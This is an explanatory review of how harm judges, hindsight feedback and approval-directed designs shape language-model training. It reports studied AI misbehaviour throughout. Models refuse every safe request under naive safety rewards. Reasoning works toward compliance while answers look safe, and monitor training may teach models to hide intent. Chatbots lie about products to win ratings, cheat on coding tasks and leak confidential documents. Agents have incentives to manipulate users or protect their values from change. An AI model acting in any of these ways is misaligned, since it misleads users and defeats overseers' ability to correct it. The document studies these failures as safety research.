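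Training a judge on severity grades may also make it more accurate. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, trained two judges for conversations about images. The judge trained on safe and unsafe labels was right 78% of the time and wrongly flagged 47% of safe cases. The one trained on labels that divided unsafe cases into minor, moderate and severe was right 85% of the time and wrongly flagged 20% of safe cases.

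### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a question about setting off pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 answered it in full but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information, even though an answer to either version could do the same damage.

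For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to rewarding what it calls safe completions, which are answers that help as much as the safety policy allows. The reward is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has an s of 0 and a borderline one falls in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. Full instructions with h = 0.9 and s = 0 earn nothing, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.6.

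Multiplying the scores has an advantage over subtracting a penalty, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for an s of 0. Milder violations can still be rewarded, however. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 scores 0.7, which is higher than the fully safe answer's score.

OpenAI also changed how it scores safety for requests about wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the score depended on whether the user was seeking advice on how to do wrong. Under the new one, it depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This resembles counterfactual harm because it implies a comparison with what the person could do without the answer, but the judge has to guess at that comparison from the prompt and the answer. Intent still matters in one case. If a user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise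 allow.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

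GPT-5's safety gains over o3 were larger, at 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. Among unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Judge models produced all of these figures, but human reviewers also favoured the safe-completion model. In the controlled comparison, reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. This is fairly good evidence that the gains aren't specific to OpenAI's judge models, although the reviewers, like those models, judged only the text. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals toward safe,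 informative answers.

### Rewarding the look of safety

If a judge's score counts only forbidden content, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. When Mu and colleagues first trained a model on human safety ratings, it refused every safe request in their evaluation and got a perfect safety score. The training data contained too few examples in which a refusal was ranked low because the request was harmless.

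Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving bare refusals little credit. Their safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A basic refusal scores 0 or 1, and the top scores go to answers that also give warnings and guidance. They argue that such answers are generally safer, and a warning does sometimes stop someone from getting hurt. But the scale also rewards a "stronger advisory tone", so a model could raise its score by sounding more responsible without preventing any harm. Khursheed and colleagues' scale avoids this problem by giving refusals and warnings the same rating, but it gives no credit for harm that a warning prevents.

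Judges can also miss harm in text they never score. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but the reward usually depends only on the answer. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, gave harmful requests to five such models. Under ordinary prompting, the reasoning and the answer differed in safety in 0–26% of cases on one test and 6–22% on another. In the more common mismatch, the reasoning worked toward complying but the answer looked safe. The researchers call this deceptive, but a mismatch alone doesn't show intent to deceive.

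Zhou and colleagues reduced the mismatch by also rewarding safe reasoning, but this may teach models to hide their intent. Khursheed and colleagues, who left reasoning out of their rewards, cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of the reasoning had that effect.

### A shared blind spot

Developers can check a cheap judge with a stronger one, but this works only if the two make different mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability p that an answer meaningfully helps cause harm. In such a system, developers accept Jev's high-confidence verdicts and send uncertain cases to a stronger judge. A harmful answer that Jev rates as safe with high confidence therefore never reaches the stronger judge.

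Among answers that people had labelled, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety judges, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed about 3 of them. Adding another judge of this kind therefore helps much less than its overall accuracy would imply.

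Lee and colleagues then trained two chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1 − p as the reward for harmful prompts. They used a separate judge, Qwen3Guard, to identify harmful answers that Jev had passed. These answers became rarer in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But in most comparisons, they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers.

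Training can make a model much safer even as the judge misses a larger share of the harmful answers that remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the judge misses 15 of them. If training removes 80 of the 85 it catches and 9 of the 15 it misses, 11 harmful answers remain. The judge misses 6 of these, or 55%, compared with 15% before.

When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to a yes or no for the reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. A rounded reward gives the same score to answers with a 5% and a 45% chance of being harmful, so training doesn't favour the safer one. The models trained this way still did better than the original on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

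When WildGuard supplied the reward, two other judges were used to measure how often it passed harmful answers. In one run, the rate rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to the first judge but showed no clear change according to the second. Most of the answers behind the rise began like refusals but did not refuse, and the second judge flagged only 18 of 310. A judge used for measurement can therefore miss the same harm as the judge that supplies the reward.

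People reviewed 200 answers from the end of two Jev runs. They labelled as harmful only 13.3% of the answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, so the automatic measurements greatly overstated the remaining harm. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one of the ten confidently passed answers whose final human label was harmful. Ten is a small sample, and none of the ten was labelled harmful by both annotators, so some of the answers that all three models missed may be ones whose harm is debatable.

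### Kinds of harm missing from training

A harm penalty can fail on a new kind of harm because the judge doesn't recognise it, or because the trained model doesn't apply what it learned. Judges can also be less reliable on some familiar topics than on others. In Lee and colleagues' runs with the rounded reward, passed harm rose significantly only on medical and mental-health prompts, by 5.2 and 6.7 points. Their other measuring judge found no significant change on those prompts, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to check each topic separately.

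Khursheed and colleagues showed how unevenly a trained model can apply a rule. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a "constitution" of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. Training used documents about the rules, example answers, and rewards from a judge that checked answers against the constitution.

The trained models cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks that stated how they would be graded, but about as often on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Judges had rewarded the trained models for following a rule against harm in conversation, but when the models acted on their own in simulated office work, two of the three took harmful actions, such as leaking confidential documents, more often than the original (9.6% and 6.5% of tests, compared with 2.4%).

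The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. After 60 steps of training to answer harmful requests written in a particular style, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that style, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. A model trained on a constitution without the harm rule gave harmful answers about as often at 60 steps, so the harm rule doesn't explain the delay.

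In 92% of their harmful answers, the models first argued that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", so they hadn't simply forgotten the rules. After the same training, the original model reasoned this way in 34% of its harmful answers. In a separate experiment that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the researchers also rewarded answers to constitution questions, some about not gaming a metric, but this didn't reduce the cheating.

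Explaining the reasons for a rule might help a model apply it more widely. Khursheed and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in support. Li and colleagues found that explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules, and Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons can improve how alignment generalises. In their own experiment, Khursheed and colleagues found little difference between giving no reason, saying that the constitution assigns the rules, and deriving the rules from loyalty to America. This is only weak evidence against the other studies, because the model learned to avoid harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on trust, which doesn't explain why hurting people is bad. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution.

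In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in language models' internal representations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers calculate a direction by averaging these lists over each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

Researchers compared models' internal activations on harmful and harmless requests that the models had either refused or accepted. At the last word of the request, the activations grouped mainly by harm, so those for a harmful request that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the full prompt, after the standard markers that follow a request, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

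To test whether the directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. When they shifted the model's internal representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, its reply changed from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it along the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". The researchers acknowledge that the refusal direction may represent typical refusal words more than the idea of declining. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five families of models.

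A harm penalty could therefore teach a model to refuse more without changing which requests it treats as harmful. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds that harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, a model trained on some categories might learn a general way of refusing but fail to recognise which requests in a new category it should refuse. This evidence is indirect because the experiments used models that already had safety training, and they measured the harmfulness of requests rather than answers.

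### Whose judgement of harm?

A sceptic could object, with good reason, that a harm label is just another opinion, so a harm judge is really predicting disapproval. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred answers that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which is useless to anyone elsewhere. Lee and colleagues' annotators worked from shared guidelines, but their agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI also warns that handing safety checks to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases.

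But the question a judge answers still affects which mistakes it makes. Khursheed and colleagues had one judge rate how fully an answer delivered what the user asked for, ignoring whether the request was appropriate. This judge could give full marks to a thorough answer to a dangerous request and almost none to a refusal. Their harm judge would rank the refusal higher. Both ratings are subjective, but training on one would push a model in the opposite direction from training on the other.

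In the earlier example of food supplements, users accept bad advice because the harm takes a month to appear. A harm judge whose guidelines or training cover the supplement's danger can penalise the advice at once. If neither covers it, the judge may keep passing the advice even after users fall ill and complain. Those complaints would raise a penalty based on rejection, but would not change the harm judge's score until somebody updated the judge.

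## Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

Complaints from users who have fallen ill are better evidence of harm than what those users thought when they first read the advice. Developers can therefore keep people's verdicts as the basis of a penalty but ask for them later. Feedback that people give after seeing what an answer led to is hindsight feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collect it without waiting for the consequences or exposing anyone to them. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a verdict. (RLHS is short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

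### Foresight and hindsight value

Someone who rates advice on the spot has to guess how it will turn out. The advice itself affects that guess, so an assistant can earn a better rating by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues describe the problem by comparing two expected values:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) · EU(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one where a television has 8K resolution, and z is the person's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the expected utility when a person in state of mind z acts in world s. Foresight value weights EU(s, z) by b, the person's own belief in s, while hindsight value weights it by w, the probability of s according to a world model that predicts events without access to the conversation.

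The assistant's answer changes z. This affects both the foresight and hindsight values by changing what the person does, but it also affects the foresight value by changing how well they expect it to go.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant claims that one of the televisions is 8K, the customer is 95% sure the claim is true and buys the television. The lie's foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, while the truth's is 0 because the customer buys nothing, so training on immediate ratings rewards the lie. A world model that includes the television's real resolution gives the lie a hindsight value of −1, which is lower than the truth's 0.

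Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the evaluator sees further ahead. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the unseen remainder can shift the comparison between two answers by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step. With γ at 0.9 and a range of 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees true consequences and judges them correctly apart from random error. Both assumptions are doubtful outside a simple shop.

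### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table with each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features, and in some versions can't see the prices either. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price.

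Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbot, reasons about the conversation, and then buys one of the products or nothing. To produce training data, it visits two shops and says whose service it prefers. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for training under each task, and varied what the customer knew when making them:

- With immediate feedback, the customer compares the shops straight after the conversations.
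- With partial hindsight, the customer first learns limited facts about the outcome, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement.
- With full ("oracle") hindsight, the customer receives all the outcome information, including what partial hindsight leaves out about the other products.

The researchers scored the true utility of each choice separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions play 3D films and cost $1,475 and $1,807, buying the more expensive one scores 0.82.

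Under immediate feedback, satisfaction ratings rose during training while true utility fell. Llama-2-7B, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a true utility of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. Full hindsight also aligned ratings with utility. Results were similar with Llama-3-8B, with other training methods, and in simulated restaurant recommendation and course advising.

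Under immediate feedback, PPO reduced true utility more than DPO did. DPO, which trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons, left true utility at −0.51. A likely reason is that PPO lets the model keep trying new answers during training and scores each one with the reward, so the model has more chances to find misleading answers that score well.

Partial hindsight still left one way to mislead customers. In a failure case reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentions only the more expensive one and says that no others qualify. The customer buys it and finds that it has adjustable racks, so under partial hindsight they have no reason to complain. To object, they would have to know about the cheaper model and compare the two, and counterfactual harm requires the same comparison.

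### Human participants and other tasks

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is how often buyers returned it.

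| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company comparing the two chatbots by immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The result is strong evidence that people's later ratings can correct their earlier ones. But the participants could judge easily, because the experimenters gave them a single requirement and then told buyers whether the product met it.

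The simulated customer also seems realistic for this task. In ten scenarios, its preferred shop always matched the majority choice of 30 participants, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to show that agreement is close to perfect in general.

The effects of training extended beyond shopping. The researchers tested models trained only in the shop on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented content, and TrustLLM, a broader test of trustworthiness. On TruthfulQA, the model trained with hindsight was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. The other two tests gave these results for Llama-3-8B:

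| Test | Original | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval: dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval: summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM: average accuracy on invented content | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM: change in answers to suit the user (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TrustLLM: refusals to reveal private information | 62% | 58% | 71% |

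Most of these differences are small, but nearly all are in the same direction. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing customers became somewhat less reliable on unrelated tasks, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot began lying about bookings after training only on advice. Hindsight training had the opposite effect. Some of the gain may come from general caution, since refusing to reveal an email address has little to do with honest sales advice. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests the same trained models for indifference to truth and reports that immediate feedback systematically increases this too.

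### What the simulation has to get right

Predicting the outcome is easy in the shop, because the product table contains the answer. The food supplement example shows how much more the method needs elsewhere. With the figures used earlier, the harmful answer wins unless users reject it more than 35% of the time. If q is the chance that the simulation shows the illness, m is the share of users who reject the advice after seeing it, and 10% reject it otherwise, then

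rejection rate = q · m + (1 − q) · 0.10

The simulation has to show the illness at least 32% of the time if 90% of users would object to it, and at least 63% of the time if only half would.

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do less damage than errors in a person's beliefs, because the assistant can't influence the world model's errors. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the much smaller assistant itself, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. However, the assistant can influence which product the customer buys, so if the world model consistently overrates some products, training will favour answers that steer customers toward them.

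In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attempted a much harder forecast, of what could follow from a chatbot's advice over days, months and years. Their system has a language model list possible events, then events that could follow from those. It labels each event by likelihood and severity, picks out groups of people whom the most important events would affect, and writes feedback from each group's point of view. The chatbot then revises its advice, and the researchers also used the revisions as training examples.

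GPT-4o judged the revised answers better than answers from a debate between models in 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons on three safety tests. The models trained on revisions also did better than competing models, though with more ties. But GPT-4o was judging how safe the text looked, so these results don't show that the forecasts were accurate. Of the errors the researchers found in the forecasts, 72% were events that didn't follow causally from earlier ones. They also tested the system on a disguised version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and it predicted an investigation and public anger. The forecasting model's training data presumably included coverage of the real scandal, so this is weak evidence that it can foresee new harms.

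A strong harm judge might also gain little from simulated reactions to familiar harms that it can already predict. *Augur* (2026) tested models on 50 product and policy decisions, with and without simulated reactions from the people affected. GPT-5.2 was right 46% of the time when given only the decision's title, and the simulation raised this by 20 percentage points. Claude Opus was already right 84% of the time and did slightly worse with the simulation.

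### When seeing the outcome doesn't change the verdict

Hindsight feedback penalises harm only if the person minds it once they see it, and some people don't. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's support went on to end relationships, move home and confront supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. A simulation could help by telling the evaluator that the belief was false, but only if the evaluator accepted the correction.

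The difficulty is greater if the assistant has changed what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories and would score being shown one at −100. Once the material has persuaded him, he scores it at +100. An AI system that maximises Bob's final verdict has an incentive to convert him, even if it can act only once. The researchers call this objective "carte blanche" for influence. Liang and colleagues' definitions treat the person's preferences as fixed, so their method protects against false expectations but not against changed values.

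Carroll and colleagues point out that showing evaluators more of the future can reveal delayed harms, such as the trust a website loses through clickbait, but also gives slow manipulation time to work. Judging outcomes by the person's original preferences would stop the system from earning approval by changing those preferences, but it would also ignore legitimate changes of mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

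Feedback given in hindsight also does little for people outside the conversation. In the shop example, the customer stuck with the wrong television gives the verdict, but in a quarrel the other person still has no say. Sun and colleagues address this by simulating feedback from affected groups, although a language model may predict different complaints from those the group would make. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that any long-term objective must state whose welfare it covers, over what period and by which values. It also notes the risk of paternalism, since a developer who penalises advice for its long-term effects may be overruling what the user wants now.

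### Waiting for real consequences

Using real outcomes would remove the need for a world model, but they arrive slowly and are hard to connect to a particular answer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect them. BITE asks the user for a rating after a chatbot conversation about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework. When the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for a new rating.

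Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They had 182 relevant conversations and gave a second rating for 71 of them, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of these. Ratings of harmfulness changed in only 15 cases, but rose in all of them. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

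The study shows that developers can collect delayed verdicts in ordinary use, but provides little evidence of how often these differ from immediate ones. The fall in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and no other change was significant. Most of the conversations were about homework. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias could explain some of the changes, because they had no objective measure of outcomes.

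Some delayed effects wouldn't show up in a second rating. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a 2025 study of AI companionship, found that participants felt better during conversations with an AI that sought a relationship than with one that avoided it. The advantage faded over repeated sessions and brought no lasting benefit to their wellbeing. The study suggests that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than directly harmful. Participants could hardly report a missed opportunity themselves, because they didn't know how they would have felt otherwise. The researchers could estimate it only by comparing groups.

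None of these studies of real outcomes used the outcomes to train a model. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes turning measures such as loss of skill into rewards or limits for training, and says existing methods use only immediate preferences. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for wellbeing, says this is difficult because companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and because such outcomes are hard to turn into frequent training signals. Even in medicine, where outcomes are often recorded, *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained its model in simulated consultations and scored it on proxies for patient outcomes. It warns that without outside clinical evidence, the model and its judge could come to share blind spots.

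A small sample of real outcomes could still help check a simulation. If the simulation had predicted that 5% of people who followed some advice would later fall ill, and 30% did, the developer would know to correct the simulation before training on more of its forecasts.

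## Arguments for and against relying on people's disapproval

Suppose an adult wants to fast for ten days on water alone for religious reasons, and asks a chatbot to help her plan it. She knows the general risks, including fainting and dangerous changes in her blood salts. A penalty on harm would probably push the chatbot to refuse or to talk her out of it, while a penalty on predicted rejection would push it to help, because she would reject a refusal. Disapproval often fails as a measure of harm, but it may be the better guide in cases like hers.

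### The case for disapproval

To compute a harm-based penalty, somebody has to weigh the risk of injury against the religious value of the fast. A doctor, a priest and the woman herself could each do this differently without getting a fact wrong. Her disapproval is much easier to establish, because the chatbot can show her a draft plan and see whether she turns it down.

Users also have authority over their own lives. Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and many people object to it even when it works. In medicine, a competent adult can generally refuse a life-saving operation, provided she understands what she is refusing. A chatbot that withholds help whenever it predicts harm ignores users' informed consent and applies one view of acceptable risk to everyone.

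A defender of harm-based penalties could reply that being overruled is itself a harm, so the penalty should include it. That is reasonable, but the developer would then have to estimate how much each person minds being overruled, which requires predicting rejection.

But consent has limits. The woman can accept risks to herself but not risks to a baby she is breastfeeding. Her consent also counts for less if an eating disorder or pressure from others led to the request, and a chatbot may be unable to tell.

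### Approval-directed agents

Disapproval can also keep a system open to correction when its idea of harm is wrong. *Approval directed agents*, an essay from the 2010s by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, builds a design around this idea. It describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to give an actual rating. Because the ratings are hypothetical, Arthur can also estimate what they would be if Hugh had more time, assistants and computing power.

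The usual alternative to relying on approval is to give an agent a goal and let it find ways to achieve it. If the goal is slightly wrong, a capable agent has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. Christiano expects an approval-directed agent to fail less severely. If its overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent works carelessly, and the overseer can notice this and rate more carefully. The agent also has no fixed theory of what is good, so in an unforeseen situation it does what the overseer would favour.

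In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that an approval-directed agent would accept correction almost automatically. An agent told to shut down would do so if its overseer would approve, even if it believed that it could serve people better by staying on. Similarly, if a developer had overestimated the danger of fasting, an approval-directed chatbot would stop refusing once it learned that its overseer disapproved of the refusals, whereas a harm-based penalty would keep favouring them until somebody changed the estimate.

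The overseer has to choose ratings carefully. Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, deciding whether to cross a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur crosses, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action.

The same problem arises with the fast if it has a 1% chance of killing the woman and the rating depends on how it turns out. Suppose the overseer instead gives 1 to help that ends well, −200 to help that ends in death, and 0.8 to insisting on a medical check first. Helping at once has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so the chatbot insists on the check. These ratings work only because they reflect the overseer's judgement of harm. Approval-direction still depends on such a judgement, but a person makes it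 and can revise it.

Christiano's argument doesn't necessarily apply to a chatbot penalised for thumbs-downs in training. His hypothetical agent, Arthur, predicts approval and acts on the prediction, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Christiano warns that agents selected for high approval in test cases may not seek approval elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but didn't make them reliably maximise it.

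### Approval now or approval later

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, returned to the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski that compares two kinds of agent. One tries to get a high rating from a person in the future, so it has a reason to deceive or manipulate that person. The other judges each plan by what the person thinks of it now, and people generally disapprove of plans to manipulate them.

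An agent of the first kind might persuade the fasting woman that her dizziness is a sign of spiritual progress, so that she thanks it afterwards. An agent of the second kind would drop this plan because she would reject it today. Judging plans by people's present views therefore offers some protection against cases like that of Carroll and colleagues' Bob, who approves in the end only because the system has changed his values.

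Byrnes argues that nobody could inspect the billions of plans such agents would consider, so the agents would need a learned model of the person, and that model could be wrong. A commenter asked what would correct the model if the approval it predicted drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan for alignment.

The person may also not understand the plan. Christiano accepts that the weaker of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. He proposes giving Hugh AI assistants and using each generation of agents to help oversee the next. Byrnes doubts that the algorithms proposed for this would work very well. Another commenter suggests rewarding the agent for explanations that a simulated person can follow.

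Even a verdict given before the action can be manipulated. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano worries that an agent could optimise its proposals so strongly for approval that viewing one would distort a person's judgement. If reading the fasting plan misled the woman, asking for her verdict before the fast would give her little protection.

### Approval and sympathy

Byrnes also offers an account of why people care about each other, and it gives reasons to doubt that approval is enough. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he treats the brain as a learning system with its own reward signals, and distinguishes two that matter here:

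- Sympathy reward is pleasure when friends or admired people seem happy, and displeasure when they seem to suffer.
- Approval reward is pleasure when such people seem to think well of oneself or one's actions, and displeasure when they seem not to.

Approval reward makes people want to help, follow norms, gain status, get credit and avoid blame. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), another of Byrnes's posts, it affects people even when nobody is watching, because imagining an admired person's reaction is enough to trigger it. People can take pride in honesty that no one will ever notice, and someone who is sure they won't be found out may still feel a little of the discomfort of being caught.

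Sympathy reward doesn't depend on an audience, but it may not arise if someone doesn't recognise the victim as a person. Byrnes says it also fails or weakens when people aren't thinking about the victim, see the victim as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that the victim is fine. Because sympathy is painful, people have a motive to create these conditions, most simply by looking away. He thinks approval reward helps explain why people often help anyway, since others admire compassion. But he lists similar conditions under which approval reward fails.

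Sympathy can also lead people to override others' wishes. In Byrnes's account, it gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, but approval reward usually stops them. An assistant driven only by sympathy might secretly try to get sugar into the fasting woman's water, while one driven only by approval would leave her water alone but might tell her whatever she wanted to hear.

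This theory is about people, and the brain circuit behind it is hypothetical. When a commenter proposed experiments to test it, Byrnes doubted they would settle much, because he could explain almost any result. The two motives are still worth distinguishing, but the theory is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave.

### Why approval might not restrain a very capable AI

Training a model on people's ratings doesn't necessarily give it anything like approval reward. Byrnes imagines a developer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to want to be noticed following the rules, but to take no pride in following them. A penalty on thumbs-downs resembles this button because it depends on output that people can see, whereas approval reward in humans also depends on their private thoughts and plans.

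Byrnes's doubts about very capable AI depend on how developers build it. Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement would have approval reward only if programmers wrote it into the reward, and he says nobody knows how to do that. Even a good copy of the human mechanism might work differently in a system that hasn't grown up in a human body and society. The copy could also leave the agent wanting to impress people in the future, which would give it a reason to protect that desire from change.

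Language models imitate people, so they already behave somewhat as if they had approval reward. Researchers disagree about whether this would last in more powerful models. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to become the very capable AI that worries him. He told one commenter that he had strong concerns about using approval reward in such AI, but no proof that it would fail.

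Other commenters on Byrnes's post raised objections that are also relevant to rejection-based penalties. One worried that an AI could learn to game its internal judge. Another reported having done something similar. They replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character, and then felt proud of selfish acts. A third pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and asked why a very capable AI would care more about human approval.

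Some readers questioned the theory itself. One objected that if approval reward can explain why people save up for a car, it can explain almost anything, so it is hard to say what the theory predicts. Another disputed the assumption that intelligence is ruthless by default, since humans are the only example of general intelligence at that level and most of them care about others. Byrnes answered that intelligence can exist without compassion, since about 1% of people are largely sociopathic and others can switch off compassion for their enemies.

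One reader suggested that any intelligent agent might learn to do what its community approves of, because it can't foresee whose help it will need. Byrnes replied that a smart agent also learns why a rule of thumb works, and drops the rule when it no longer serves the agent's goals. For example, he usually wears boots in the snow, but knows when he can do without them. If he is right, a capable system that had learned only that rejection interferes with its goals might ignore people's objections once they no longer interfered.

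### What she would reject if she knew more

One compromise is to penalise what a person would reject if fully informed. Suppose the woman mentioned her diabetes medicine earlier in the conversation but doesn't know that taking it while fasting could make her blood sugar dangerously low. If she is 10% likely to reject the plan now but 90% likely to reject it once she knows the risk, the penalty is based on the 90%.

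The developer must then predict an opinion that she doesn't yet hold. Christiano argues that this is less demanding than it sounds, because the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. If an agent must choose which of two boxes contains a diamond, the overseer can judge the choice by the agent's evidence, without opening the boxes. Similarly, the chatbot must take the medicine into account, but not a heart defect that nobody has detected.

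Ordinary feedback contains few informed opinions, so developers would have to inform some people and ask them again. Christiano doubts that even week-long discussions with AI assistants would always inform people well enough. Longer reflection can also introduce another error by changing what people value. In *Approval directed agents*, he therefore prefers to ask what someone would say after a few hours.

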